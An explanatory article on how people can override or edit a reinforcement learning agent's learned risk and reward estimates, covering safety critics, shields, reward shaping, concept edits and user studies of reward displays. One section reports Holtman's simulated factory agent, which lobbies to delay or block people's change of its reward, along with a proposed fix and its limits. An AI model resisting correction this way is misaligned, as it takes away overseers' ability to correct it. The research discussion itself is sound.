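# Human override and editing of learned risk and reward estimates in reinforcement learning

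## What are learned risk and reward estimates, and what does it mean to edit them?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns how to act by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a number called a reward that scores each result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher total rewards. Researchers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. Most agents learn to estimate how much reward an action is likely to bring and, in safety work, how likely it is to end in harm. The agent acts on these estimates, so a wrong estimate can lead to a wrong action.

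Someone watching a robot may stop it at that point, or may go further and change the risk or reward estimate behind its mistake. Researchers do not yet know how much people gain from seeing these estimates, or whether someone who knows the building well but has never trained a model can correct them without making the agent less accurate or less safe. Few experiments have combined display and editing, so most of the evidence concerns one or the other.

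### States, rewards and Q-values

Reinforcement learning is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form. At each step the agent is in a state (for a robot, its position and sensor readings). It takes an action, moves to a new state with some probability, and receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

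A delivery robot might earn 10 for reaching its goal and lose 1 for every step. It can take a short route of 3 steps that passes an open stairwell, or a long route of 7 steps that has no stairs. If the robot doesn't fall, the undiscounted returns (γ = 1) are 7 for the short route and 3 for the long one.

A Q-value is the agent's estimate of such a total before it acts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines it as the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Because the estimate includes everything the agent will do afterwards, the same action can have a high value under a careful policy and a low one under a reckless policy.

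### Counting danger apart from reward

Safety researchers usually track cost separately from reward. In a constrained Markov decision process, the environment returns both a reward and a cost, which might be 1 when the robot falls and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a limit d, and the agent must find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most d. Reward and cost each have their own Q-value. *SGPC* (2026), which presents a recent algorithm for this problem, calls them Q_r and Q_c and uses the same formula for both.

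Kushwaha and colleagues show how the constrained problem leads to a penalised reward, r − λc, which recombines the reward r and the cost c using a weight λ. Many algorithms adjust λ during training, raising it while the agent exceeds the cost limit and lowering it when the agent is below the limit.

In the stairwell example the price is fixed: a fall costs 50. Suppose the robot has learned that the short route carries a fall risk of 0.02. The route then looks worth 7 − 50 × 0.02 = 6, twice the value of the long route, and the robot takes it. The true risk is 0.20, which makes the route worth 7 − 50 × 0.20 = −3. The two routes break even where 7 − 50p = 3, at a risk of p = 0.08. An estimate of 0.10, half the true risk, would therefore have done no harm, but this one is only a tenth of it. (The sum ignores the goal reward that a fallen robot would miss. Counting it would push the break-even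 point down a little.)

A penalty for falls can combine the risk and reward estimates into one score, but keeping them separate lets a designer limit risk regardless of reward. Suppose the long route took 30 steps, for a return of −20. With a penalty of 50 per fall, the robot would be right to prefer the short route even at its true risk, because that route would score −3. A risk limit of 0.08 would still forbid the short route. Whether to use a penalty or a limit is a judgement about the task, and changing the penalty is a different decision from changing the limit.

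A limit on expected cost also allows occasional accidents, as long as the average stays low. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast it with constraints that must hold at every step, such as the torque limit on a robot arm, where a single breach can ruin the hardware. Designers often enforce these per-step constraints with a separate filter on the agent's actions.

### How a risk critic learns

A risk critic, or safety critic, is a learned function that takes a state and an action and returns the expected discounted sum of future costs:

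Q_risk(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

The training algorithm can update the critic after each step, without waiting to observe the whole sum of costs. It compares the critic's current output with the target c + γ Q_risk(s′, a′), where c is the cost just observed, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. It then adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference, and repeats this over many recorded steps.

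Suppose all the falls on the short route happen on the second of its three moves, beside the top stair. Each fall adds 1 to the target for that move and each safe crossing adds 0, so with enough crossings the estimate settles near 0.20. The robot never falls on the first move, but the target for that move includes γ times the estimate for the second. This raises the risk estimate at the fork, where the robot can still choose its route.

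*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses a slightly different target, c + (1 − c)γ Q_risk(s′, a′). An episode in this setting ends at the first violation, so the factor (1 − c) removes the future risk term when a violation occurs. With γ equal to 1, the critic estimates the probability that the agent will ever violate the constraint. The risks of 0.02 and 0.20 in the stairwell example are probabilities of this kind.

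A smaller γ changes what the number means. At γ = 0.9, a certain fall ten steps from now contributes 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Anyone who reads that 0.35 as roughly a one in three chance of falling has badly misread it, and would probably make a bad correction as a result.

### The shield

The simplest use of a risk critic is as a shield that replaces any action whose Q_risk exceeds the threshold. Designs differ in how they choose the replacement. Thananjeyan and colleagues hand control to a second policy, trained only to reduce the estimated risk. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, set the probability of every action above the threshold to zero and let the agent choose among the rest. The rule in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) picks the action with the highest expected reward among those at or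 below the threshold. Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, apply a shield of the same form to an agent whose estimates they also show to people.

A shield needs a rule for when every candidate action fails its test. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent samples up to 100 candidate actions and, if all their risk estimates are above the threshold, carries out the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold also changes during training, and equals (1 − γ) times the gap between the permitted failure rate and the rate in the previous round. With γ at 0.99, a permitted rate of 0.10 and an observed rate of 0.05, the threshold is 0.0005, a value few people could set by intuition.

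For the stairwell robot, the natural threshold is the break-even risk of 0.08. The shield allows the short route because the learned estimate is 0.02, but it would block the route if it used the true risk. A shield's protection therefore depends on the critic's accuracy. Thananjeyan and colleagues state that their mechanism protects the agent if the critic is correct and the recovery policy reduces the risk.

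The gains can be large when the critic is good enough. *Recovery RL* traded off task successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method on six simulated tasks, and about 3 times more efficiently on a physical surgical robot steering around obstacles. These experiments tested algorithms and did not measure whether users understood the risk estimates or could correct them.

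### Reward models

In many tasks, nobody can write the reward as a formula. The standard example is judging which of two chatbot answers is better. Engineers instead train a reward model, a learned function that scores states, actions or answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method. People compare pairs of answers, and the training algorithm fits scores r that make their choices probable under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers answer i to answer j is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)). Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

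The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 5 to the scores of all answers to a question leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the zero level of a reward model arbitrary for each prompt. A reward score of 3.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another answer's score, whereas a caretaker can check an undiscounted fall risk of 0.20 against experience.

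A reward model scores only the input it is given, whereas a Q-value estimates the total reward likely to follow an action. An agent can learn Q-values from a reward model's scores, and an error in the reward model then affects every estimate based on it.

### Where the estimates go wrong

The most common reason is a lack of accidents to learn from. A robot that crosses the stairwell passage ten times, with a true risk of falling of 0.20 each time, has about an 11% chance of never falling, which would leave its critic with no evidence of danger. Bharadhwaj and colleagues concede that an agent learning online from only a failure signal must fail a few times during training. Thananjeyan and colleagues partly avoid this by collecting violations in advance, for example by steering the agent at the nearest obstacle. When a robot arm had to pull out a block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded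 steps were enough, but performance fell significantly with fewer. Other researchers replace real accidents with imagined behaviour.

A critic can learn its training signal accurately and still give bad estimates, because the signal itself can be wrong. If the robot's cost signal comes from a tilt sensor, a stumble that the banister catches is recorded as 0. Reward signals can be wrong in the same way. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes a boat-racing agent that earned more reward by hitting targets along the track than by heading for the finish. With reward models, the problem tends to be in the comparisons used to train them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how a model can give more weight to "high detail" or "polite tone" even where they are irrelevant, because many of the preferred answers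 happened to have them.

An estimate can also become outdated when the environment changes. A critic trained when the floor was dry may have been right to estimate a risk of 0.02, but that estimate can become wrong after someone changes the floor polish. A change in the agent's own behaviour can have much the same effect, because Q_risk depends on the policy that follows the action. Srinivasan and colleagues explain how this produces false alarms. If the training data include a random policy from the start of learning, a cautious step can look unsafe merely because reckless steps came after it. They address this by training the critic on behaviour that the critic itself already constrains.

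Some estimates are deliberately inaccurate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues add a term to the training objective that pushes the estimated probability of failure above its true value, so that the agent explores more cautiously. In five simulated robot domains, this cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. A person who lowers such an estimate because it seems too high may be right about the risk and still remove a margin that was protecting the robot.

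### Override, edit and feedback

An override replaces or blocks the agent's action at one moment but leaves the stored estimate unchanged. If a caretaker grabs the robot at the fork and turns it round, the estimate is still 0.02, and the robot will head for the stairs again tomorrow. An edit changes something stored that later decisions will use. Feedback is a rating, comparison or demonstration from which the agent must infer a change. If a caretaker presses a "bad" button near the stairs, the algorithm has to work out whether the complaint was about the stairs, the speed or the scratched wall. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi add that feedback is also hard to interpret because human responses always lag behind the action and may refer to a single state or a whole sequence.

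Real systems combine overrides and edits. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a grid with lava pits in which a human blocks the fatal move and also sends the agent a reward of −200 or lower. The block is an override, and the substituted reward is an edit that makes the agent less likely to try the move again through ordinary learning. The agent gets no explicit signal that anyone intervened and observes only that it stayed where it was and received the low reward.

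There are several places where a person could make an edit, and the stairwell robot shows how much they differ.

| What the person changes | In the stairwell example | What else follows |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Charge 4 for entering the passage; the short route now looks worth 2 | The charge remains after someone fits a gate to the stairs |
| Cost | Raise the price of a fall from 50 to 250; the short route looks worth 2 | Falls weigh five times as much everywhere in the building |
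| Q-value | Raise the fall risk from 0.02 to 0.20; the short route looks worth −3 | Estimates for similar places may shift too, if the critic is a neural network |
| Threshold | Lower the shield's limit from 0.08 to 0.01 | The shield also blocks other actions with estimates between 0.01 and 0.08 |
| Rule | Forbid the passage | The ban holds on days when the passage is safe |
| Concept that feeds the estimate | Switch "the floor is wet" from no to yes | Every estimate that depends on wetness moves; none does if the critic never learned the link |

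Most of these would send the robot the long way round, so an observer at the fork could not tell them apart, but they can lead to different behavior elsewhere. Suppose the robot reaches a ramp where its risk estimate of 0.03 is accurate and the detour takes 4 extra steps. Under the old penalty, the expected loss on the ramp is 1.5, so the robot should use it. With a penalty of 250, the expected loss is 7.5, so the robot takes the detour. The person has compensated for a wrong probability by setting a wrong penalty, which also applies in places they were not thinking about.

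A person's Q-values can be rough and still be good enough for removing bad actions, if the options are far apart. Abel and colleagues prove that if the person's values are all within β of the true optimal ones, and the system removes every action that the person rates more than 2β below the best, it never removes an optimal action, and no remaining action is more than 4β worse than the best. Suppose a caretaker rates the two routes at −2 and 2, when the true values are −3 and 3. With β = 1, the gap of 4 exceeds 2β, so the system removes the short route. However, the system must know β, and the experiments used programs in place of human advisers.

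Few studies have examined direct editing of stored values. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi sorted selected work from 2010 to 2019 by the part of the agent that human input changed, and listed eight entries under the reward function and three under the value function. In all three value-function entries, the human input was a demonstration, which counts as feedback here because nobody inspected a stored value and replaced it.

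## What happens in the agent when a person changes an estimate?

Suppose the caretaker changes the stairwell robot's stored estimate of fall risk from 0.02 to 0.25. The new estimate is slightly above the true risk of 0.20, which does no harm here. At the next fork, the shield blocks the short route because 0.25 exceeds its limit of 0.08, so the robot takes the long route. The edit takes effect immediately, without training, but it may not last because the learning algorithm is still running.

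### Why a corrected Q-value drifts back

Many agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the algorithm samples again and again. The robot's buffer still holds the old crossings, nearly all of them without a fall. Treat the short route for now as a single action. Each replayed safe crossing then has a target of 0, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the algorithm moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards that target. After n such updates the estimate is

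0.25 × 0.9ⁿ

The estimate falls to 0.087 after 10 updates and 0.078 after 11, when the shield lets the robot take the short route again. After 24 updates the estimate is back to 0.02. These updates can all run overnight while the robot is charging.

The outcome depends on the crossings recorded in the buffer. If a share m of them ended in a fall, the estimate after n updates is, on average, m + (0.25 − m) × 0.9ⁿ. With m at 0.02, the shield keeps blocking the route for 12 updates and stops on the 13th. With m at 0.20, the estimate settles at 0.20 and the shield continues to block the route. Learning therefore erases an edit only where the records differ from it. That would be welcome if the records were good, but the caretaker changed the estimate because they were not.

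The effect also depends on which estimate the caretaker changes. The short route consists of three moves, and updates move the estimate at the fork towards the one for the next move, past the stairs. Someone watching the robot choose at the fork would probably change only the estimate there, and later updates would pull it back towards the 0.02 stored for the next move. If the caretaker instead changes the estimate for the move past the stairs to 0.25, and something holds it there, the estimate at the fork rises without further edits and passes 0.08 after 3 updates.

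### Making an edit last

The crudest remedy is to lock the value so that the algorithm skips it during updates. The value then stays at 0.25 until someone unlocks it, even after a builder fits a gate to the stairs. Locking also requires a table with a separate entry for each situation, which a neural network doesn't have.

A second remedy is to store the edit as data. If 50 recorded crossings with one fall produced the estimate of 0.02, then adding 15 invented falls raises the share to 16 in 65, or about 0.25, and replay now keeps the estimate high. A system could also create such records from a person's overrides. Real experience could later outweigh the invented falls. Once the gate is in place, 135 safe crossings would bring the share down to 0.08. But the shield blocks the short route, so the robot never makes those crossings. An edit that sets a risk too high stops the robot from collecting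 the evidence that would correct it, whereas the robot discovers by falling that a risk was set too low.

The designer can instead leave the estimate alone and keep the correction in a separate layer, which the agent checks before it acts. Several interactive reinforcement learning systems work this way, though they store advice about actions rather than corrected risks. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) observe that most interactive reinforcement learning agents use a piece of advice once and discard it, so the trainer has to keep repeating it. Their agent records the advice with the state and applies it again when that state recurs.

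Bignold and colleagues also argue that an agent must be able to stop following stored advice. People give wrong advice through negligence, misunderstanding, slow reactions or malice, and an agent that always obeys it will never discover the better action. The system would already need the solution to the task to identify the bad advice, so they let all advice expire through a method called probabilistic policy reuse. The agent follows stored advice with a probability that falls over time as it relies more on its own policy. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) sets the starting probability at 80%.

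That design is sensible for hints that speed up learning, but it is a poor way to keep a robot off the stairs. The robot could ignore the ban in one decision out of five from the first day, and the ban would weaken on schedule whether or not the robot had learned anything about falling.

### How far an edit spreads

A neural network computes all its estimates from the same weights, so changing one estimate means changing weights that others use. This applies to risk critics and to the reward models behind chatbots. For example, suppose a critic has only two weights, and adds one wherever the floor changes height and the other wherever there is an open edge. The stairs have both features, while the ramp has only the change in height. To raise the estimate for the stairs by 0.23 with the smallest possible change, training adds 0.115 to each weight. This also raises the estimate for the ramp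 from an accurate 0.03 to 0.145, and the shield blocks the ramp too. Including recorded ramp crossings in the same training would limit the error, but the caretaker would first have to suspect that the ramp was affected.

A separate layer has the opposite difficulty because the system must decide when a new situation is similar enough for the old advice to apply. Liang and Cruz counted how often agents found earlier advice that matched their situation in four simulated control tasks. Two tasks involve balancing a pole, and two involve making a four-legged robot called Ant walk, once with full information and once without readings of its speed. Trained networks stood in for human advisers and gave advice on half the steps.

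| How the agent matches situations | Cart-Pole | Inverted Pendulum | Ant | Ant, speed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same state | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same cluster of states | 6,032 | 5,892 | 141,952 | 73,990 |
| Learned similarity (one of two encoders tried) | 28,025 | 16,553 | 119,721 | 63,288 |

Stored advice is nearly useless on these tasks if it applies only when a state matches exactly, because a state made of continuous readings almost never recurs. Clustering solves this by applying advice to a whole group of states, but the groups can be crude. The standard procedure for choosing the number of clusters gave only two for Ant, whose state consists of 105 numbers, so advice for one posture could apply to a wide range of others.

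Liang and Cruz replaced the clusters with a neural network that condenses the last 16 states into a short vector, and let the agent reuse advice when two vectors were similar enough. This sped up early learning, but the results depended heavily on the similarity threshold. On Ant, a lower threshold led to more reuse and faster early learning, but the agent kept applying advice that no longer suited it and failed to converge. The method was also sensitive to errors in the advice, since it matches similar situations without checking whether the advice was right. A caretaker using such a system would have little idea how many situations a single correction had affected.

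Rules let the person choose directly which states a correction applies to. In the rule-based version by Bignold and colleagues, a trainer might tell a simulated car to turn right if there is an obstacle on its left. The system displays the current state and the action the agent intends to take. If the trainer disagrees, it also displays the earlier state in which the trainer recommended that action and lists the differences between the two. The trainer then writes a rule that distinguishes them. For the stairwell robot, the list on the day after the builder's visit might contain "gate: closed", and the caretaker could make an exception to the ban without knowing any of the other rules. Rules improved the agent's performance about as much as state-by-state advice did, with far fewer interactions. The study did not test showing people risk or reward estimates.

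### Changing the reward

An edit to the reward reaches the agent's choices more slowly, because the agent acts on Q-values and has to relearn them. The Bellman equation describes the relation that those values must satisfy:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (the average, over possible next states s′, of the best Q(s′, a′))

With a penalty of 50 for a fall and an estimated risk of 0.02, the three moves of the short route have Q-values of 6, 7 and 9. The values rise towards the goal because fewer step penalties remain. If the caretaker adds a penalty of 4 to the second move, which passes the stairs, none of the Q-values changes immediately. When the algorithm next updates the second move, the target is 3 instead of 7. The target for the first move is always 1 less than the second move's current value, so the first value can start to fall only after the second has fallen.

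If each update replaced the old value completely, the robot would need two trips before it preferred the long route, which is worth 3. At a learning rate of 0.1, it needs 27 trips. At the true risk of 0.20, 27 real trips would include about five falls, and the robot would probably learn to avoid the stairs from the falls before it learned to from the charge. An engineer can avoid these falls by replaying recorded trips instead, provided the software also recomputes the reward in each record. Otherwise the records still contain the old reward, and replaying them counteracts the edit.

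Once the agent has learned the new reward, the change lasts because every later update includes the penalty. The change also spreads backwards to every route that leads through the passage, including routes the caretaker has never thought about.

### Which reward changes leave the best policy alone

People often add extra rewards to guide an agent that learns slowly, but these rewards can change what the agent ends up doing. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported that an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal began riding in a loop, collecting the extra reward over and over.

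Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and on every move from s to s′ add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The best policy under the new reward is then also the best policy under the old one. The reason is easiest to see with γ equal to 1. Along any path the potentials in the middle cancel, which leaves the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, and a loop earns nothing. In terms of Q-values, the addition lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

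Ng and colleagues also proved that any change that does not have this form, except rescaling all the rewards, may make a worse policy look best unless one knows more about the environment.

The penalty of 4 for passing the stairs changes the robot's route because it does not have the potential form. If an engineer replaced it with a potential of −4 for the passage and 0 everywhere else, the robot would lose 4 on entering and regain 4 on leaving. It would still value the short route at 6 and take it. A potential can help an agent find the best policy for its reward sooner, but if a caretaker needs to correct the reward itself, the correction has to fall outside the class of changes that the theorem covers.

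*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) connects this result to the editing of Q-values. It compares a learner that receives potential-based rewards with one that receives none but has Φ(s) added to its Q-values before training. Given the same experience, the two always make identical updates, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. A potential-based reward therefore has the same effect as a one-off edit of the starting Q-values, and further learning gradually erases that effect, just as replay erased the caretaker's 0.25.

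Shaping rewards with perfectly accurate value estimates can still fail to speed up learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the true optimal values as potentials on a 25-by-25 grid. How easily the agent could recognise good actions from the shaped rewards still depended on its initial Q-values.

Stored praise and blame can cause the same problem as the bicycle reward. When a trainer rates the agent live, the extra rewards end once the trainer stops. Bignold and colleagues point out that a system that saves the ratings and replays them on every visit adds a lasting reward, which may not have the potential form, and the agent may never learn the best policy. This gives them another reason to let advice fade. A person who wants to keep revising hints during training can instead change the potentials over time. Abel and colleagues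 cite a proof by Devlin and Kudenko that this does not alter the best policy.

### Changing the threshold or the price of a fall

A new threshold applies everywhere from the agent's next decision. Lowering the shield's limit from 0.08 to 0.01 blocks the short route, but it also blocks the ramp, whose risk is accurately estimated at 0.03. Replay does not change the threshold, so if the critic later learns that the stairs carry a risk of 0.20, the limit stays at 0.01 even though the original 0.08 would now be enough to block them. Where the training algorithm sets the threshold itself, as in the method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, the next round of training would overwrite the caretaker's number.

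The estimates can also change afterwards, because a stricter shield makes the agent behave more carefully. With further training, some estimates may fall far enough that the shield allows actions it used to block.

If the agent stores risk and reward separately and combines them when it chooses an action, raising the penalty for a fall from 50 to 250 takes effect as quickly as setting a new threshold. If it has learned a single combined score, it must relearn that score step by step, as it did with the penalty for passing the stairs.

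### Changing a concept

Researchers have also built agents that make decisions using concepts people can name. In a concept bottleneck model, a function g turns the raw input into concepts such as "the door is open", and a function f chooses the action from those concepts alone. The policy is π(s) = f(g(s)), so when a person changes a concept, f chooses the action using the new value.

Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, trained such agents on simple video games and tested in simulation whether corrections would help. They first corrupted the concepts, changing each one at random with probability 0.2 in three games with discrete concepts and adding random noise in a pole-balancing game with continuous concepts. The agents' rewards dropped sharply, then recovered as the researchers reset one concept after another to its true value. In one example from a game with a locked door,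 correcting only the concept of whether the door was open changed the agent's action to the right one.

A program, rather than a person, made the corrections in this test. It took the true values from the game, made no mistakes, and corrected the concepts in order of how much each improved the reward, which a person would not know. The errors were also artificial. The trained agent got about 5% of its concepts wrong in the door game, and its real mistakes may not be scattered at random. The experiment does show that f responds sensibly to better concepts, which human correction requires.

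A correction of this type also lasts for only one camera image. If the caretaker switches "the floor is wet" to yes, g computes the concept again from the next image and may return to no. To make the change last, someone has to store the image with its correct label and retrain g. That might not take many labels. Ye and colleagues needed at most 500 to train their agents on the three simpler games and up to 5,000 on two harder ones.

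A person can also remove a concept rather than correct its value. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoBots, agents that compute relations such as distance and speed between the objects on the screen, then choose an action with a decision tree that a person can read. The researchers used SCoBots to find an unexpected fault in agents that play Pong, a video game in which two paddles return a ball. The opposing paddle always follows the ball, so an agent can score well by watching that paddle. When the researchers hid the opposing paddle, a conventional agent could no longer catch the ball.

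Delfosse and colleagues fixed the fault by removing the opponent's position from the distances available to the agent, so it had to rely on the ball. Such an edit lasts because the agent cannot relearn to depend on something it cannot observe, but it requires training the policy on the reduced set of concepts. The SCoBots matched or beat conventional agents across nine Atari games. For that comparison, the researchers supplied object positions from separate software and treated learning from imperfect object detection as a separate question.

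SCoBots also let an expert write extra rewards in terms of concepts, for example a penalty that grows with the distance between the paddle and the ball. Such a penalty doesn't have to take the potential form, so it can change the best policy as well as speed up learning. In both systems, the concepts lead directly to actions. Neither study tested whether a person could correct a risk estimate by correcting the concepts behind it.

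### Keeping human input outside the learner

In the lava-pit scheme of Abel and colleagues, a "protocol program" sits between the agent and its environment and can change the states the agent observes, the actions it carries out and the rewards it receives. The person works only through this program, so they change nothing inside the agent directly and don't need to know how it learns. When the person blocks a fatal action, the program stores the state and action in a table and blocks that combination automatically from then on. Once the agent has tried every fatal action, the person can stop watching.

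Nothing that happens inside the agent changes the edits in such a layer. Replay cannot gradually undo them, and an engineer can replace the learning algorithm and keep the table. The substituted reward also changes the agent's estimates much faster than the caretaker's penalty of 4. If the program blocks the stairwell robot at the fork and returns a reward of −200, a single blocked attempt at a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the value of the short route from 6 to −14, far below the long route's value of 3.

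Abel and colleagues tested blocking in a game where the agent catches a ball with a paddle, and they added a huge penalty for moving too fast. A program did the blocking instead of a person. After 400,000 actions, the agent without blocking played almost as well as the agent with it, but its total return over that period was about five times worse. Blocking did not seem to interfere with the agent's learning.

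Because of this separation, the agent cannot ask the person a useful question, and the person cannot see what the agent already knows. A table also fails when there are infinitely many states, for the same reason that exact matching failed on Ant. Abel and colleagues propose training a classifier on the person's decisions to block or allow, but they note several difficulties. The person may have to watch for a very long time. The classifier must recognise every catastrophic action, even when the agent's behaviour leads it into new situations. Some dangers also require early action. A fast car must brake well before an obstacle, so the person has to object before anything looks wrong.

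### When the agent can foresee the edit

The stairwell robot learns from records of the building and has no model of the caretaker, so it cannot plan around an edit. A more capable agent might predict that people are about to change its reward. If the new reward would make its current plans score worse, it gains by delaying the change.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) demonstrates this with a simulated car factory. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with broad human-like abilities.) At first the agent earns 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. After the sixth step, people change the reward so that each petrol car loses the agent 2 points. In each step the agent can make ten cars, or it can make nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby for a delay. It gives up 2 points by lobbying,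 but if this delays the change by one step, it earns 20 points in that extra step instead of 10. An ordinary reward-maximising agent lobbies, and when lobbying is effective enough, the people never make the change.

Holtman's remedy separates two reward functions. People can replace the "payload" function through an input terminal, while a fixed "container" function uses whichever payload is current. When the payload changes, the container adds a balancing term equal to the total the agent could have expected under the old payload minus the total it can expect under the new one. In the factory, with 19 steps left and no discounting, the agent could expect 380 points under the old payload and 190 under the new one, so the balancing term gives it the missing 190. The agent therefore gains nothing by delaying the change, and in the simulation it stops lobbying at every level of influence tested.

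The proof assumes that the terminal works and correctly reports changes of payload, and that the copy of the payload inside the agent's processor affects the outside world only through the agent's actions. A real machine might not meet these conditions. Even if it does, the agent is indifferent only to the signal and might still take the terminal apart for spare parts. The basic model also assumes that the agent plans perfectly with an accurate model of the world, although Holtman extends the design to agents that learn.

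The incentive to interfere can also return. In a second simulation, if people see the factory ignore the new payload, they eventually disable its petrol machinery. The protected agent never ignores the payload, but its balancing term includes a calculation of what would happen if it did. That calculation makes lobbying worthwhile again when the agent's influence is intermediate, but not when it is very weak or very strong.

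The protected agent also plans as though its current payload will never change. Holtman compares this to a government office that keeps applying a policy until the day it ends. In one run, one step before the switch to electric cars, the agent stops production to build extra petrol-car equipment that it never uses. In another, it skips maintenance on the electric-car machinery, which later breaks down permanently. Adding a penalty for neglected maintenance to the first payload prevents the breakdown, but people have to think of it before they ask for electric cars.

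## Do people understand an agent better when they see its estimates?

A caretaker who wants to correct the stairwell robot first has to notice that its fall risk of 0.02 is wrong. Watching the robot may not reveal this, because a second robot that estimated the risk correctly at 0.20 but had a penalty of only 10 per fall would also take the short route, valuing it at 7 − 10 × 0.20 = 5. A caretaker who could see the numbers would know to raise the risk estimate in the first robot and the penalty in the second.

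Researchers have shown people an agent's estimated values and asked them to describe the agent, predict its actions or judge its safety. The participants could not change the values, so these experiments measure understanding but not whether people could edit the values well.

### Measuring understanding

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes four tests of how well a person understands a robot's reward. It considers only linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features such as steps taken or falls.

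In the free-response test, the person describes what the robot cares about, and a researcher turns the answer into a set H of features and rankings between them. The score compares H with the robot's true set R:

score = |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|

The stairwell robot's reward has three features (reaching the goal, taking a step and falling) and three rankings (a fall outweighs the goal, and both outweigh a step). A caretaker who mentions only the goal and falls, and says that falls matter more, identifies three of the six items and scores 0.5. If they also wrongly say that the robot avoids carpets, the score drops to 3/7. A second test uses the same formula but lets people choose features from a list that includes some false ones.

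The other two tests concern behaviour. In preference elicitation, people choose the best of several paths, and the score is the share of choices that match the robot's reward. In the best-demonstration test, they produce the path that they think the robot's reward favours. If R* is the reward of the best path and R_H the reward of the person's path, the score is

1 − (R* − R_H) / R*

At the true fall risk, the long route earns the highest reward, 3. A caretaker who demonstrates it with two wasted steps gets a reward of 1 and a score of 1/3. One who demonstrates the short route gets a reward of −3 and a score of −1. Sanneman and Shah add the four scores with equal weight, which makes sense only if they all run from 0 to 1, so the sum may be misleading where rewards can be negative.

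Researchers expected that showing people features and weights directly would work better in simple tasks, and that demonstrations would work better in complex ones. They planned an experiment to test this, and *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* later compared a broad range of reward explanations in scenarios of varying complexity.

All four tests measure what people know about the reward, so a study of risk displays needs separate questions about risk. A caretaker could score full marks by knowing that the penalty for a fall is 50, without knowing that the robot estimates the risk of a fall at 0.02.

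### Splitting a value into its parts

If the stairwell robot displays Q-values of 6 and 3, the caretaker learns which route it prefers but not why. Reward decomposition addresses this by learning a separate Q-value for each type of reward c. The parts add up to the total:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

| | Goal | Steps | Falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | −3 | −1 | 6 |
| Long route | 10 | −7 | 0 | 3 |

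The −1 entry is suspicious. Someone who has seen one in five crossings end in a fall, and knows that a fall gives a reward of −50, would expect −10 instead.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested this kind of display on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom majored in computer science or had taken a course in artificial intelligence. Their agent played a simple strategy game in which it attacked one of four map areas each turn. It used a separate neural network to learn each of six types of reward, including damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones.

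A control group saw only the game and the score. A second group also saw reward bars, which showed the agent's Q-value for each type of reward. A third saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect a value, and a fourth saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move before they saw the move and its explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored each description against a list of the main principles behind the agent's decisions.

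Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). The bars probably helped a good deal. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher than people who had not (p = 0.012), while the result for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). But half of the people in the pooled reward-bar group had also seen saliency maps, so the comparison doesn't show that bars are enough by themselves.

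The displays helped much less with prediction. No group did consistently better than the others, and none improved over the 14 decisions. When the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of a similar set, every group did worse than random guessing. At three other decisions, the people with both displays had the lowest accuracy and the control group had the highest. One control participant correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both displays tried to use everything they had seen and got it wrong. The group with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

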